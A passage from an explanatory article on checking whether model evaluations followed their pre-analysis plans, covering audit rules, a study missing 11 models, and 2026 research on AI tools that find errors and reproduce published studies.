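| Random order within pairs | Compare start times with the attached schedule |
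| Failed requests repeated up to three times | Count the attempts at each request |
| Nobody sees success rates early | Search the access records for the score files, if the evaluator kept any |

The last rule is the weakest, since a script can't check what somebody saw on a colleague's screen. It also can't check whether the reason for an amendment is honest. But it would have caught on the first day that 11 models were missing from Naboulsi's study. The study's software now includes a test that fixes the planned number at 23, so later edits can't hide the gap.

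AI tools may be able to check whether a study followed rules written in prose. *The Utility of AI Tools in Auditing Adherence to Pre-Analysis Plans* (Clemens and Mahajan, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, addresses this use directly.

AI is improving rapidly at the related task of finding errors in research papers. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) measured how many known errors in policy evaluations AI checkers can find. The best models found about 30% eighteen months earlier, five in six by February 2026, and 99% in July 2026. The 99% figure comes from papers with one known error each, and it doesn't measure false alarms, which matter a great deal to anyone who must follow up every flag.

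*An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) reports an automated check of the published data and code of 4,452 economics articles, which flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of them (78%). If a tool flagged deviations from plans at a similar rate, people would have to decide which ones mattered.

How to divide the work between people and AI is less clear. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which tried to reproduce social science findings with no AI, with ChatGPT as an assistant, or with ChatGPT in the lead. The teams led by ChatGPT did worst, and the teams assisted by it did no better than those without AI. The experiment predates the model that reached 99%, so this ranking may no longer hold.

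Nobody is likely to commission an audit of a $500 comparison, but the evaluator could release the checking script with the logs and ask a colleague outside the project to run it, read 30 random transcripts and sign the result. This would take perhaps a day. The colleague should get the locked plan before the report, because someone who has read a persuasive report first may not notice what the plan specified.
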